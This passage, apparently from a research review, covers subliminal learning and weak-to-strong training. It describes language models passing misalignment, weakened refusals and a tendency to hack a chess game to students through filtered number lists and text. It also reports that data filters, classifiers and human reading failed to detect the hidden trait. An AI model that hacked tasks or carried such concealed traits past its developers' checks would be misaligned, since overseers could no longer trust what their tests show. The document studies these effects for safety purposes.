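The constant c is the same for both. The formulas assume that the models are linear, that the student has plenty of pictures, and that its representation of backgrounds is unrelated to the supervisor's.

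Suppose the minority makes up 10% of the supervisor's training data and 50% of the test data. The shortcut then adds 0.16c to the supervisor's error. It adds nothing to the student's error if the student's pictures are also 10% minority, but it adds 0.16c if someone balances them to 50% as a seemingly sensible precaution. The supervisor labels most reliably when the mix of pictures resembles its training data, so a different mix passes more of its error on to the student.

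Liu and colleagues tested this on four image datasets with ten pairings of pretrained models, training only the last layer of each. When the supervisor's and student's pictures were equally skewed, students on average outscored their supervisors on all four datasets. Balancing only the student's pictures reduced this gain in 32 of 40 cases, and reduced the gain in accuracy on the model's worst group in 22 of 30. When the supervisor was trained on balanced data, giving the student more minority pictures increased the gain in 36 of 40 cases. These gains compare each student with its own supervisor, so they don't measure how much the student itself uses the shortcut.

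The proposed remedy is to train the student a second time, on the pictures it is most confident about. The second round uses a loss that limits the penalty for contradicting a label. If the student lowers its probability for the supervisor's answer from 1% to 0.01%, the usual penalty doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, but the penalty in one version of the new loss rises only from 1.37 to 1.43. This makes it easier for the student to keep disagreeing with the supervisor when it is confident.

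This gave students higher average accuracy than ordinary weak-to-strong students in 67 of 70 comparisons, with relative gains of about 4% to 12% depending on the dataset. Accuracy on the worst-off group improved by about 4% to 21%. On Waterbirds, the remedy also helped more than the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues.

When the supervisor had learned from skewed data and the student's pictures were balanced, the student was most confident about majority pictures, nearly all of which the supervisor had labelled correctly. The student's second round of training used the pictures it was most confident about, which left out many minority pictures, whose labels were more likely to reflect the shortcut. Even with fewer minority pictures, this second round improved accuracy on the worst-off group in Waterbirds by 32%.

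*Trust Functions* (2026) instead filters the supervisor's labels with a separate network, which learns from correctly labelled examples to predict, from the supervisor's internal activations, whether each label is right. The student then trains only on the labels that this network rates most likely to be right. Burns and colleagues had tried a simpler filter, keeping the labels in which the supervisor was most confident, but it helped only when the labels were very poor.

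A student can also be fair without being accurate. In the theory of Liu and colleagues, a student has the same error on both groups if it is trained on balanced pictures and represents backgrounds differently from its supervisor. This holds even if the supervisor was biased, but that bias can still increase the student's error on both groups.

### Fairness, robustness and privacy

Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Trust*, measured four properties other than ordinary accuracy, mainly with a supervisor of 14 million parameters and a student of 410 million:

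- **Fairness:** how much more often the model predicts an income over $50,000 for one sex than for the other.
- **Robustness to style:** accuracy in judging whether film reviews are positive after a change of style, for example into Shakespearean language.
- **Adversarial robustness:** accuracy on text altered to mislead models.
- **Privacy:** how much of an email from the Enron company the model reproduces when it gets only the beginning. Less is better.

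They first trained both models in the ordinary way. Next they added a training objective for the property to the supervisor alone, and finally to both models. The table compares the student with its supervisor in each case.

| Property | Ordinary training | Objective for the supervisor only | Objective for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Equally unfair | No fairer | Fairer |
| Robustness to style | Better | Better (75% against 72%) | Better |
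| Adversarial robustness | Better | No better | Better |
| Privacy (share reproduced) | Worse (45% against 18%) | Worse (44% against 14%) | Worse (26% against 14%) |

The students in the first two columns were trained the same way except for the supervisor's labels, so the ordinary student serves as a control. When only the supervisor had the extra objective, its student also became fairer and more resistant to misleading text than the control. The student must have acquired both improvements through the labels. A good property can therefore carry over from a supervisor to a larger student even when only the supervisor was trained for it.

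The student's unfairness under ordinary training may not come from its supervisor. In census data like these, more men than women earn over $50,000, so a model trained on correct labels would also predict high incomes for men more often.

The student doesn't seem to inherit its worse privacy from the supervisor either. The student trained on a separate set of emails, and larger models tend to memorise more of their training text. Protecting only the supervisor's training data hardly changed how much the student reproduced.

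The extra objectives for fairness and adversarial robustness reduced task accuracy by at most 1.5%. The adversarial robustness result also depended on the supervisor's size. When the supervisor had 70 million parameters, the student no longer became more robust than its supervisor, even when both were trained with the extra objective.

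## Experiments with shared base models: traits passed through unrelated data

In the weak-to-strong experiments, researchers looked for the supervisor's faults in the student on the same task the supervisor had labeled, so the content of the training data could explain what the student picked up. Researchers studying subliminal learning try to rule out that explanation by using data unrelated to the trait and deleting anything that might hint at it. In most of these experiments, the teacher and student share a base model, so both start from the same pretrained weights.

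### Owls, misalignment and lists of numbers

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. The researchers give a model a trait by fine-tuning it or by using a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's request. This teacher then produces data in a narrow format, such as number sequences, code or step-by-step reasoning about maths problems. The researchers filter out explicit references to the trait, fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining data, and test that copy for the trait.

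In the main experiment, researchers use a system prompt to make the teacher love a particular animal, such as owls, and then have it continue lists of numbers. The student trains on the numbers without the prompt. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release on the journal version of the work, reports that students of a GPT-4.1 teacher mentioned its favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. Those control students also trained on number lists, so the difference comes from the teacher's preference, not the format. Students also picked up preferences from code the teacher wrote.

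The same method also transmitted misalignment, a tendency to give harmful or hostile answers to ordinary questions. Students trained on a misaligned teacher's numbers became misaligned, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Students trained on such a teacher's reasoning about maths problems also became misaligned, although the researchers kept only solutions that reached the right answer and contained nothing misaligned. Control students of aligned teachers stayed aligned.

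Keeping only correct solutions is also a natural way to improve a student, because it never trains on its teacher's wrong answers. In this experiment, the filter removed maths mistakes but did not stop the student from acquiring the trait. A student could therefore, in principle, surpass its teacher at maths and become misaligned in the same training run, though the experiment studied the trait and not whether the student surpassed its teacher.

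Cloud and colleagues couldn't reliably find the trait in the data. Using language models to classify the data failed, as did giving models many examples in the prompt, and the researchers noticed nothing when they read examples themselves.

Transfer depended on the teacher's and student's base models. Numbers generated by a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed students based on the same model, but not students based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other, which Cloud and colleagues attribute to a shared starting checkpoint. This pattern fits their theorem about models that start from the same weights. The journal version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, widens the condition slightly, to base models that are the same or "behaviourally matched". Some later studies have found weaker transfer between models that meet neither condition.

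### Skills, a conditional habit and cheating at chess

One sentence of instructions is enough to make a model prefer owls. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested four traits more complex than this preference, two of them skills, using Qwen models of 9 to 35 billion parameters.

For the hardest test, the researchers made a tiny neural network with 420 random parameters that turns four whole numbers into four others. No language model could have been trained on this function before, and the teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn it. The teacher then continued lists of words and answered everyday instructions, and the researchers discarded every text that contained a digit or a word from the task. The student trained on the remaining 260,000 texts to match the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens at each position. The researchers had also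 removed digits and number words from these tokens.

Each model's score is its R², the share of the variation in the function's outputs that the model's predictions explain. Always giving the average answer scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1. The teacher scored 0.92 and the student 0.38. The best linear formula, fitted to true examples of the function, scored 0.27. The student beat that formula without seeing any examples of the function, so it must have learned part of the function's nonlinear shape from word lists and everyday answers.

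That student was the best of three, each taught a different random function. The other two scored 0.25 and 0.21, slightly below the linear formulas for their functions. A model that knew nothing about the function would score zero or less, so every student picked up some information about its function. But the evidence that students learned more than a rough linear version comes mainly from the best one. Dubiński and colleagues compared these students with the original model and with simple formulas, but not with a control student. The missing control matters less here than it would for a preference, because a control student could hardly have guessed a random function.

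When the student trained on the teacher's sampled text instead of its probabilities, it scored 0.00. However, it learned to answer with four whole numbers every time, which the original model did only 0.1% of the time. The 260,000 texts were evidently enough for the student to learn the format, but far too few for it to learn the function without the probabilities.

The second skill was counting how often a letter occurs in a list of 11 to 13 words. The original model was right 27.3% of the time. Fine-tuning raised the teacher to 97.6%, and the teacher then answered 11,000 everyday instructions unrelated to letters or spelling. A student trained on the text of those answers reached 44.1%. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions, scored 26.6%.

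Transfer was stronger when the researchers fine-tuned only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, in both models. In that version, the teacher scored 95.2% and the student 59.8%. The student's gain over the original model was about half the teacher's, although the student's training data contained no counting problems.

The third trait was answering in French when a prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. The teachers used French for 95.5% of the female names they had trained on, and never for male names or prompts without names. Their students trained on about 90,000 number lists, again matching probabilities. The students answered in French for 23.5% of those female names, for 20.2% of female names that the teachers hadn't trained on, and never without a female name, so the condition transferred along with the behaviour. The three students varied widely,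 though, from 15.0% to 38.8%.

This habit could also pass through sampled text, but that took far more data. A student trained on 4.5 million number lists, 50 times as many, began answering in French only after about 3.4 million lists. It answered in French for 17.0% of the names at one checkpoint and 8.5% at the end of training.

The last trait was a readiness to cheat. In a chess environment called ctfish, a model plays an engine that it can beat only by hacking the game, for instance by overwriting the position of the pieces. Dubiński and colleagues searched for a steering vector that would make a model hack. The steered teacher tried to hack in nearly every game and won 90.6% of its games. Students trained on this teacher's number lists hacked in 58.3% of games and won 43.2%, while the original model hacked in 10.9%. Control students, whose teachers had no steering vector or a random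 one, hacked in at most 7.3%, so training on numbers doesn't in itself make a model cheat. Each student played only 64 games, but all three students of the cheating teacher hacked in at least half of theirs.

### Prompts and steering vectors compared with students

Dubiński and colleagues tried several system prompts on the original model to see whether a simple instruction could bring out the same skills. If so, the student would have learned little more than to use abilities it already had. The best prompt for letter counting told the model to scan the text one character at a time and keep a tally, which raised accuracy from 27.3% to 29.8%. For the random function, even with 128 worked examples in the prompt, the model did worse than always giving the average answer.

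The researchers also tested the explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), that the student in effect learns a steering vector. If this explanation were complete, a well-chosen vector should reproduce everything the student does. They optimized a vector on true examples of each task and added it to one layer of the original model. For the random function, they measured R² on ordinary inputs, inputs halfway between whole numbers, and inputs written out as English words.

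| | Whole numbers | Halfway between | Written as words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Student | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Optimized steering vector | 0.39 | 0.11 | −0.13 |

The vector did as well as the student on the kind of input used to optimize it, but much worse on the other kinds. Letter counting gave a similar result. The vector scored 48.8%, between the two students. On lists where the answer was 11 to 15, beyond the range in the training examples, the vector scored 0.0%, the better student 11.1%, and the original model 0.1%.

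The student had therefore acquired something broader than this vector, although the vector had the advantage of true examples. The comparison tested only one vector, added at one layer and one position in the text, so a combination of vectors might still match the student. Steering vectors can encode more than single words, since Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, used them to give teachers biases several words long, and students acquired these biases too.

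### More data, and different data

Each list of numbers carries very little information about the teacher's trait, so larger datasets should transfer more of it. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, tested this with 16 animals, training each student and a matching control on between 1,000 and 40,000 number lists. They then checked which animal the student's preference had increased for most, relative to the control. It was the teacher's animal in only 2 of 16 cases with 1,000 lists, but in 14 with 40,000. With small datasets, it was often a better-known relative of the teacher's animal. For example, a teacher prompted to prefer tigers produced a student that leaned towards lions.

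Unsafe behaviour grew in the same way. With a teacher whose system prompt told it to be evil, these were the shares of unsafe answers to 300 questions:

| Training data | Rated by language models | Rated by people |
|---|---|---|
| Control student | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| 10,000 lists | 10.7% | 11.7% |
| 20,000 lists | 23.0% | 25.3% |
| 40,000 lists | 33.7% | 38.0% |

A developer who tested a small pilot batch of the data would have underestimated the problem by a factor of three.

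Dong and colleagues also varied the number of distinct lists while keeping the total amount of training fixed. Transfer rose with the number of distinct lists, so repeating a small dataset transfers less than using a larger one. This agrees with the theory of Xu and colleagues, in which more examples from the same teacher pass on more of what is peculiar to that teacher.

Training on number lists could also pass on mathematical skill. Students of a teacher fine-tuned on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, improved on those problems and on a harder set as they trained on more lists, while controls improved much less. This comparison with controls doesn't show that any student surpassed its teacher.

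The kind of data also matters. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned teachers to give bad advice or bad criticism in one field, such as medicine or sport, and then had them teach students on harmless prompts. They filtered out any misaligned answers that remained. Averaged over four such teachers, 83.3% of answers were misaligned. The students started at 6.7% and ended at these levels, depending on the prompts and the training method:

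| What the student trained on | Everyday requests | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Its own text, scored by the teacher | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| The teacher's full probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |

The maths dataset had more than six times as many examples and still transferred much less. Everyday requests resemble the questions used to test for misalignment, and answers to them may retain some of the teacher's manner even after filtering. It is therefore less clear than in the experiments with numbers that the data is unrelated to the trait.

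Askin and colleagues also had one misaligned model write the training answers and another supply the probabilities for the student to match. When the model supplying the probabilities was a bad medical tutor, students gave misaligned answers 52.8% of the time if it had also written the training answers, and 51.7% if a model with a different fault had written them. When that second model supplied the probabilities for the medical tutor's answers, the figure was 12.8%. With probability matching, then, the student's faults came mostly from the model that supplied the probabilities, and cleaning the training answers would have done little to prevent them.

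### How the student trains

Engineers often fine-tune a model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The rank is the number of independent directions that this addition can use in each part of the network. A low rank restricts the student, but *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found that it increased side effects such as a new favourite animal. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher prompted to love cats, a student whose weights were all trainable named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student restricted to rank 1.

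Other restrictions had the same effect. A student of rank 256 barely acquired the preference from 10,000 lists, but with a penalty on large changes, it did so about as strongly as a student of rank 8. For each setting, Feng and colleagues report the learning rate that gave the most transfer while the student could still write coherent text, so 87% is closer to a maximum than to a typical result. Dong and colleagues found an effect in the same direction, with much less transfer at rank 32 than at rank 8. In the experiment with French, the habit also almost disappeared when Dubiński and colleagues extended the same fine-tuning from the attention layers to the whole network.

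Regularization is also one of the explanations for why some students outscore their teachers. Feng and colleagues suggest that restrictions favour simple solutions, and that a simple explanation of the teacher's numbers includes its preference. If both ideas are right, the settings that help a student improve on its teacher could also make it inherit more of the teacher's traits. This is a conjecture, since the experiments with number lists measured preferences, not whether a student surpassed its teacher at anything.

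In the table above, on-policy distillation on everyday requests transferred more misalignment than training on the teacher's own text did, even though the student never trains on text that the teacher wrote. To test whether the teacher was merely reinforcing the few misaligned answers that the student already gave, Askin and colleagues removed those answers before each training step. Just as much misalignment transferred.

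Dong and colleagues found the opposite with numbers. A student that wrote its own number lists and had the teacher score them acquired much less of an animal preference than one trained on the teacher's lists. One possible reason is that in ordinary text, the teacher can influence the student through the probabilities it gives to words related to the trait, even where the student wrote something else. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found evidence for this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. When they left animal names out of the probabilities the student had to match, on-policy transfer of a preference for bears fell sharply, although some remained.

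Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the teacher's role further. Their student wrote eight lists of invented words or numbers for each prompt. A judge model that preferred a particular animal gave each list one score, which was how probable the list was under that model. Reinforcement learning then made the higher-scoring lists more likely. Kim and Choi compared each student with a twin that had the same starting weights and prompts but a judge that preferred a different animal.

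They tried 48 combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals. In 17, the student's preferences moved detectably towards its own judge's animal. The shifts were small. In the strongest case, the probability of one animal's name relative to the other's differed by about 18% between the twins. The students' actual answers rarely changed, and where they did, the evidence was weak.

These experiments show the cause of the transfer more clearly than its size. In two of the combinations, Kim and Choi had both judges score every list and trained the students on the average, which removes the judges' disagreements. The students changed as much overall as before, but the preference no longer transferred. With judges told to like rude, harsh or persuasive answers, 6 of 12 combinations showed a detectable shift at the end of training, four towards the judge's taste and two away from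 it. So even a single score per answer can carry a trait, but in these small models it carried very little.

### Related traits

Most studies test a student only for its teacher's trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers a favourite colour, animal or city and measured how much each of the 30 possible answers gained in the student. In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. In 508 of these, that answer came from the same group as the favourite, such as colours of a similar hue.

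In one example, the teacher's favourite colour was vermilion. Early in training, the student's probabilities for red, crimson, scarlet and vermilion rose together. By the end, red was tens of thousands of times as probable as in a control student, but vermilion was only about 1.2 times as probable, so a test for vermilion alone would have found almost no transfer.

These figures are gains, and an answer that starts out very improbable can gain a lot and still be rare. But Zhao and Zhong found the same pattern when they ranked the answers by final probability. A developer who tests a student only for its teacher's exact quirk could therefore miss a related quirk that the student shows more often.

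A student can also acquire the subject of a trait without the teacher's attitude toward it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) compares teachers told to love something with teachers told to hate it. Students of the loving teachers named the owl as their favourite animal in 9% of answers and crimson as their favourite colour in 65%, compared with 0% and 3% for students of the hating teachers. But students of the hating teachers still gave "owl" and "crimson" a higher probability than the original model did. Students seem to inherit both the teacher's focus on a subject and, to some extent separately, its attitude toward that subject.

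### The stage of pretraining

Tang and colleagues asked when in a model's development this kind of transfer becomes possible. They used Pythia-160M, a small open model with copies (checkpoints) saved throughout pretraining. From each checkpoint, they made a teacher that preferred a certain animal and trained students on its number lists. Transfer was weak at early checkpoints, although the teachers already showed the preference almost perfectly. Transfer rose sharply later in pretraining, at a point that varied from one model to another.

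Pairing teachers and students from different checkpoints showed that passing on a preference and acquiring one are separate abilities. The checkpoint at 85,000 steps, for example, was a better teacher than student. A formula that multiplied one number for the teacher's checkpoint by one for the student's, with a correction for how close together the checkpoints were, explained about 95% to 98% of the variation in transfer.

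On-policy distillation gave the clearest separation. Teachers taken 2,000 steps into pretraining passed a preference for bears to students from much later checkpoints. Later teachers had a stronger preference, but they passed almost none of it to students taken at 2,000 steps. This held in all 33 sets of comparisons.

A student from late in pretraining is almost certainly a better language model than a teacher from near the beginning, so being far ahead of the teacher didn't stop these students from acquiring its preference. Their lead came from pretraining, though, not from training on the teacher's outputs. A developer also can't assume that a result from testing one checkpoint on its own outputs holds for a more advanced student.

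### Students that stay below their teachers

In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a trait passes from teacher to student as the trait grows stronger in the teacher. They used steering vectors to weaken two chat models' tendency to refuse harmful requests. The steered teachers answered harmless prompts, and students trained on those answers. Control students trained on the unsteered models' answers to the same prompts. The researchers then gave every model 100 harmful requests.

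With the strongest steering, the Qwen2.5 teacher gave unsafe answers to 92% of the requests, its student to 60% and the control student to 6%. With Llama-2, the student's rate rose sharply only after the teacher's passed a threshold. When the teacher gave unsafe answers to 45% of the requests, the student did so for only 5%, close to the control student's 2%. When the teacher's rate reached 94%, the student's rose to 25%.

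The table compares these results with others for which both the teacher's and the student's levels are known. The last column shows the student's increase divided by the teacher's.

| Trait | Without the trait | Teacher | Student | Share acquired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random function, R² (Dubiński and colleagues) | 0 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 41% |
| Letter counting (Dubiński and colleagues) | 27.3% | 95.2% | 59.8% | 48% |
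| French after a female name (Dubiński and colleagues) | 0% | 95.5% | 23.5% | 25% |
| Hacking at chess (Dubiński and colleagues) | 10.9% | nearly 100% | 58.3% | about 53% |
| Unsafe answers, Qwen2.5 (König and colleagues) | 4% (teacher), 6% (control student) | 92% | 60% | 61% |
| Misaligned answers, full probabilities (Askin and colleagues) | 6.7% | 83.3% | 71.5% | 85% |

In every row, the student stays below its teacher, whether the trait is a skill or a disposition. In these comparisons, the only student that ended above a teacher with the trait was König and colleagues' Qwen2.5 student at the weakest steering, which gave 7 unsafe answers out of 100 compared with its teacher's 5. They call their estimate at that strength unreliable, and the control students also gave slightly more unsafe answers than their unsteered teachers (6 versus 4 for Qwen2.5 and 2 versus 1 for Llama-2). The excess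 therefore probably comes from noise or from fine-tuning in general, not from the trait.

Students in the earlier experiments surpassed their teachers because something besides the teacher, such as true labels, better features or errors that cancelled out, moved them towards the right answer. Lists of numbers contain nothing that would make a student better than its teacher at counting letters or fonder of owls. The student starts without the trait and copies the teacher imperfectly, so it ends up somewhere between its starting point and the teacher.

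Teachers that show a trait about equally strongly can pass on different amounts of it to their students. Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference by fine-tuning them on documents that mentioned it either at the beginning or at the end. Both groups were about equally biased when tested, but the teachers whose documents mentioned the preference at the beginning passed on much less of it.

None of these experiments establishes that a student overtook its teacher at one task while acquiring an unrelated trait, which is the case that matters most here. Dong and colleagues came closest to measuring both. They had teachers with a favourite animal write solutions to maths problems, removed every mention of the animal, and trained students on the solutions. The students acquired the preference, but their maths scores stayed within one percentage point of the control students' scores, so a maths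 test would not have revealed the change.

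## How unrelated data can carry a trait

A model uses the same weights to write numbers and to answer questions about animals. Training a teacher model to favor owls therefore very slightly changes which numbers it writes, even though the numbers have nothing to do with owls. Training a student on those numbers changes the student's weights, and if the student started out identical to the teacher, some of those changes will match the teacher's.

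### A step of imitation can't lead away from the teacher

Cloud and colleagues made this idea into a theorem. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and training has then changed the teacher's weights by a small amount d. For a given input, let J be the list of sensitivities, meaning how much the output rises when each weight rises by one unit. To a first approximation, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by J·d. If the student takes one step of gradient descent to reduce the squared difference, with learning rate η, it changes its weights by

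student's step = η × (J·d) × J

Multiplying this step by the teacher's change d shows whether the two point the same way:

d · (student's step) = η × (J·d)²

A sum of squares over many outputs and inputs can't be negative, so the angle between the student's step and the teacher's change is never more than 90 degrees, whatever the inputs are.

For example, a teacher network might have two weights, and training might have raised the first by 1 and the second by 2. If the output rises by 3 for each unit of the first weight and falls by 1 for each unit of the second, the teacher's output is 3 − 2 = 1 higher than before. The student copies this change by moving its weights in the direction (3, −1). Its second weight falls, whereas the teacher's rose, but the step as a whole agrees with the teacher's change because their dot product, 3 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 1, is positive.

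A student with different starting weights might have an output that falls by 3 for each unit increase in the first weight and rises by 1 for each unit increase in the second. It moves in the direction (−3, 1) to raise its output by the same amount, and the product is −1. This student copies the output equally well but moves away from what the teacher learned.

If the teacher's change came from a gradient step on some loss, that change points downhill on the loss. A small enough step by the student toward imitating the teacher then can't raise the loss, even though the student isn't trained on it, so imitation on one subject can teach the student another.

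The guarantee covers one small step by a student that shares the teacher's starting weights. The student may also learn nothing from that step, because J·d is zero if the two models' outputs don't differ on the chosen inputs. Many of the teachers that favor owls have the same weights as their students and differ only in their system prompt. The theorem applies to them only if a prompt acts like a small change in weights.

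### Learning digits from meaningless outputs

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network has ten digit outputs and a few auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trains on labelled digits, using only the digit outputs. The student then trains to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs on images of random noise. The student learns to classify handwritten digits even though its training data includes no handwritten digits, labels or digit outputs from the teacher.

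Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated this 100 times with three auxiliary outputs. The students classified 55.3% of test digits correctly on average, with results from 26% to 76%, where guessing would give about 10%. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, varied the conditions:

| Student | Accuracy |
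|---|---|
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.16% |
| Different starting weights | 9.52% |
| No training on the teacher's outputs | 8.37% |
| Same start, but only the auxiliary output layer trains | 8.37% |
| Same start, but only the shared layers train | 73.11% |

The last two rows show that the transfer happens in the hidden layers, which produce both the digit outputs and the auxiliary outputs. Learning digits changes the teacher's hidden layers, and this changes its auxiliary outputs. The student's hidden layers then change as it learns to match those outputs. With more auxiliary outputs, the students reached about 83%, still below their teacher.

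Both models take many steps in these experiments, so the one-step theorem doesn't strictly cover them. Throughout the student's training, Kitkana and Arora therefore compared the direction that would best imitate the auxiliary outputs with the one that would best improve digit recognition. The two were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but they pointed slightly the same way on 78% of steps. The student's whole skill at recognizing digits came from this small overlap, because when the researchers removed the part of each step that pointed toward better digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the student still matched the auxiliary outputs as well as before.

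This also makes it hard to stop the transfer by temporarily restraining the students. Kitkana and Arora tried a penalty that kept the students' outputs near their original values early in training and then faded. It slowed learning at first, but the students still reached 49.0%.

In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested how far the teacher can move from the starting point it shares with the student. As they raised the teacher's learning rate, the student's accuracy first rose because the teacher had learned more, then fell because the teacher had moved too far for the approximation to hold.

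Another experiment was closer to ordinary distillation because it used no auxiliary outputs. A network learned to recognise both digits and clothes, and further training turned it into a teacher that confused trousers with sandals. The student started from the network as it was before that further training, and learned only the teacher's digit outputs on pictures of digits. Two convolutional networks, the usual design for images, passed on essentially none of the confusion. A very narrow network of a simpler type passed on about 41% of it, with wide variation between runs, and wider ones passed on less. Simulated quantum networks passed on 95%. Sharing starting weights therefore isn't enough to pass on a trait. A student can acquire only the part of the teacher's change that shows up in the outputs it copies.

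The choice of inputs also affects how much transfers. In the digit experiment of Li and colleagues, random noise transferred more than real pictures of digits, which they attribute to noise exercising more of the network's internal directions. They then trained students on a cat-preferring Qwen2.5 teacher's responses to different kinds of prompt. The students named the cat as their favourite animal in 90.8% of answers after training on number lists, 63.1% after random gibberish and 34.3% after medical questions, compared with 2.9% for a control student trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers. The low figure for medical questions fits their explanation, but it's less clear why numbers transferred the preference more strongly than gibberish.

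### The trait as a direction in the activations

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* proposes a more specific mechanism for teachers that differ from their students only by a system prompt. The prompt shifts the teacher's internal activations. If most of that shift is the same whatever the teacher is writing, the prompt acts like a steering vector, and the student can imitate the teacher by learning to add a similar vector.

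The researchers measured two vectors in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models. The teacher's vector is the average change in activations when the prompt that creates the trait replaces a neutral one. The student's vector is the average change in activations that fine-tuning causes. During training, the student's vector came to point in much the same direction as the teacher's. In a control student trained on neutral numbers, the similarity stayed at about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction.

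They also intervened on both the teacher and the student. Removing the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer, even with the prompt still in place. Adding the vector without any prompt produced numbers that transferred the trait. In the student, undoing the change along the student's vector removed more than half of the trait, and adding that vector to the original model produced the trait without fine-tuning. As the researchers acknowledge, the vector explains much but not all of the effect.

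If this is right, we should be able to predict which traits will transfer. For 16 animals, the researchers steered the original model by adding the teacher's vector, then compared how often it named the animal with how often a trained student did. The correlation for Qwen2.5 was 0.75, and the measure also predicted transfer in Llama and OLMo models. Steering couldn't bring out four of the animals (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), and none of those transferred. Steering worked well for the peacock, but the student hadn't acquired the preference after two passes through the data, though it had after ten.

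Students also learned random steering vectors. Their activations shifted in the same direction as the teacher's, but they showed no recognisable trait. A student can therefore inherit a difference that a test of its preferences wouldn't reveal.

The same explanation accounts for why transfer fails between unrelated models. A direction that means "cat" also has accidental effects on numbers, and these effects differ from model to model. To test this, the researchers added a vector from OLMo back into OLMo, which made it worse at predicting the numbers a Qwen teacher with the same trait had written. Vectors most reliably improved a model's predictions of text that the same model had written. This evidence is indirect because no student trained on the other model's numbers, but it agrees with the failed transfer that Cloud and colleagues observed between GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5.

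Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, gave Gemma and Llama teachers a favourite animal either by prompt or by steering vector. They found that the explanation held only for the steered teachers. Students of these teachers reproduced the vector, most strongly at the layer where the researchers had added it. Students of prompted teachers also acquired the preference but showed no such pattern.

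Part of the disagreement could come from how the vectors were made. Hadley and Gultepe took theirs from requests to talk about an animal, which may not change the activations in the same way as a prompt to love the animal. But they also trained a single steering vector directly on the number lists, instead of fine-tuning a whole student. This produced no reliable preference when the lists came from prompted teachers, but worked better than ordinary fine-tuning when they came from steered teachers. Dubiński and colleagues likewise found that an optimized vector matched their student only on familiar inputs. A single vector is probably a good approximation for some models and traits, and too simple for others.

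Hadley and Gultepe also tested whether meaningful associations between animals and numbers carry the trait. For example, a model that loves cats might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. If such associations carried the trait, adding random noise to the weights should blur them and weaken the transfer. They added noise to a model and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. The shift in preference grew instead, by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama. This suggests that accidental connections carry much of the signal, which would explain why a student needs to have the same ones as its teacher. Hadley and Gultepe caution that the result doesn't prove this for models without added noise.

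### The few positions where teachers differ

At most points in a number list, a teacher that loves owls and one that loves lions would choose the same next number. Schrodi, Kempf, Barez and Brox (2026) looked for the rare exceptions, which they call divergence tokens. They took a list the owl teacher wrote, gave the portion before each position to copies of the model with other favourite animals, and marked the positions where a copy would continue differently.

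Most of the transfer disappeared when Schrodi and colleagues masked these few positions, so that the student still read the numbers there but didn't learn to predict them.

This finding replaced an earlier explanation by Zur and colleagues, who proposed that certain pairs of tokens are entangled, so making "owl" more likely also makes a number such as 087 more likely. Schrodi and colleagues showed that a preference still transfers when the student trains only on tokens without such links. They also found that paraphrasing usually destroys the signal, which is expected if the signal depends on exact choices at a few positions.

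Divergence tokens can also explain why variety in the data matters. Suppose there are 16 possible favourite animals, and each different divergence token rules out half of those that remain. Four different tokens then single out the owl, while one token repeated four times still leaves eight candidates. Gradient descent can have a similar effect without the student reasoning by elimination, because only a change towards owls lowers the loss at all four positions.

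Like Dong and colleagues, Feng and colleagues found that repetition was a poor substitute for new data. When they trained students on the same 10,000 lists for 40 passes, the preference for cats kept growing slowly, but in the less restricted students it stayed below the level that 25,800 different lists produced in two passes.

### Many weak correlations

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, give a more general account that doesn't require a teacher to write the data. They start from an approximation:

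log P(response | prompt, system prompt) ≈ φ(system prompt) · ψ(prompt, response)

Here φ turns a system prompt into a list of numbers, ψ does the same for a prompt together with its response, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Around 10,000 entries are enough to capture much of a real model's behaviour. Let v be φ for "You really love owls" minus φ for no system prompt. The owl prompt then changes the log-probability of any response by about v · ψ(prompt, response).

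For a single list of numbers, this change may be positive or negative. But averaged over the lists the owl teacher writes, the exact change is the KL divergence between the teacher with its prompt and without it, which can't be negative. The teacher's data therefore lean towards v on average, and fine-tuning on them moves the student in that direction.

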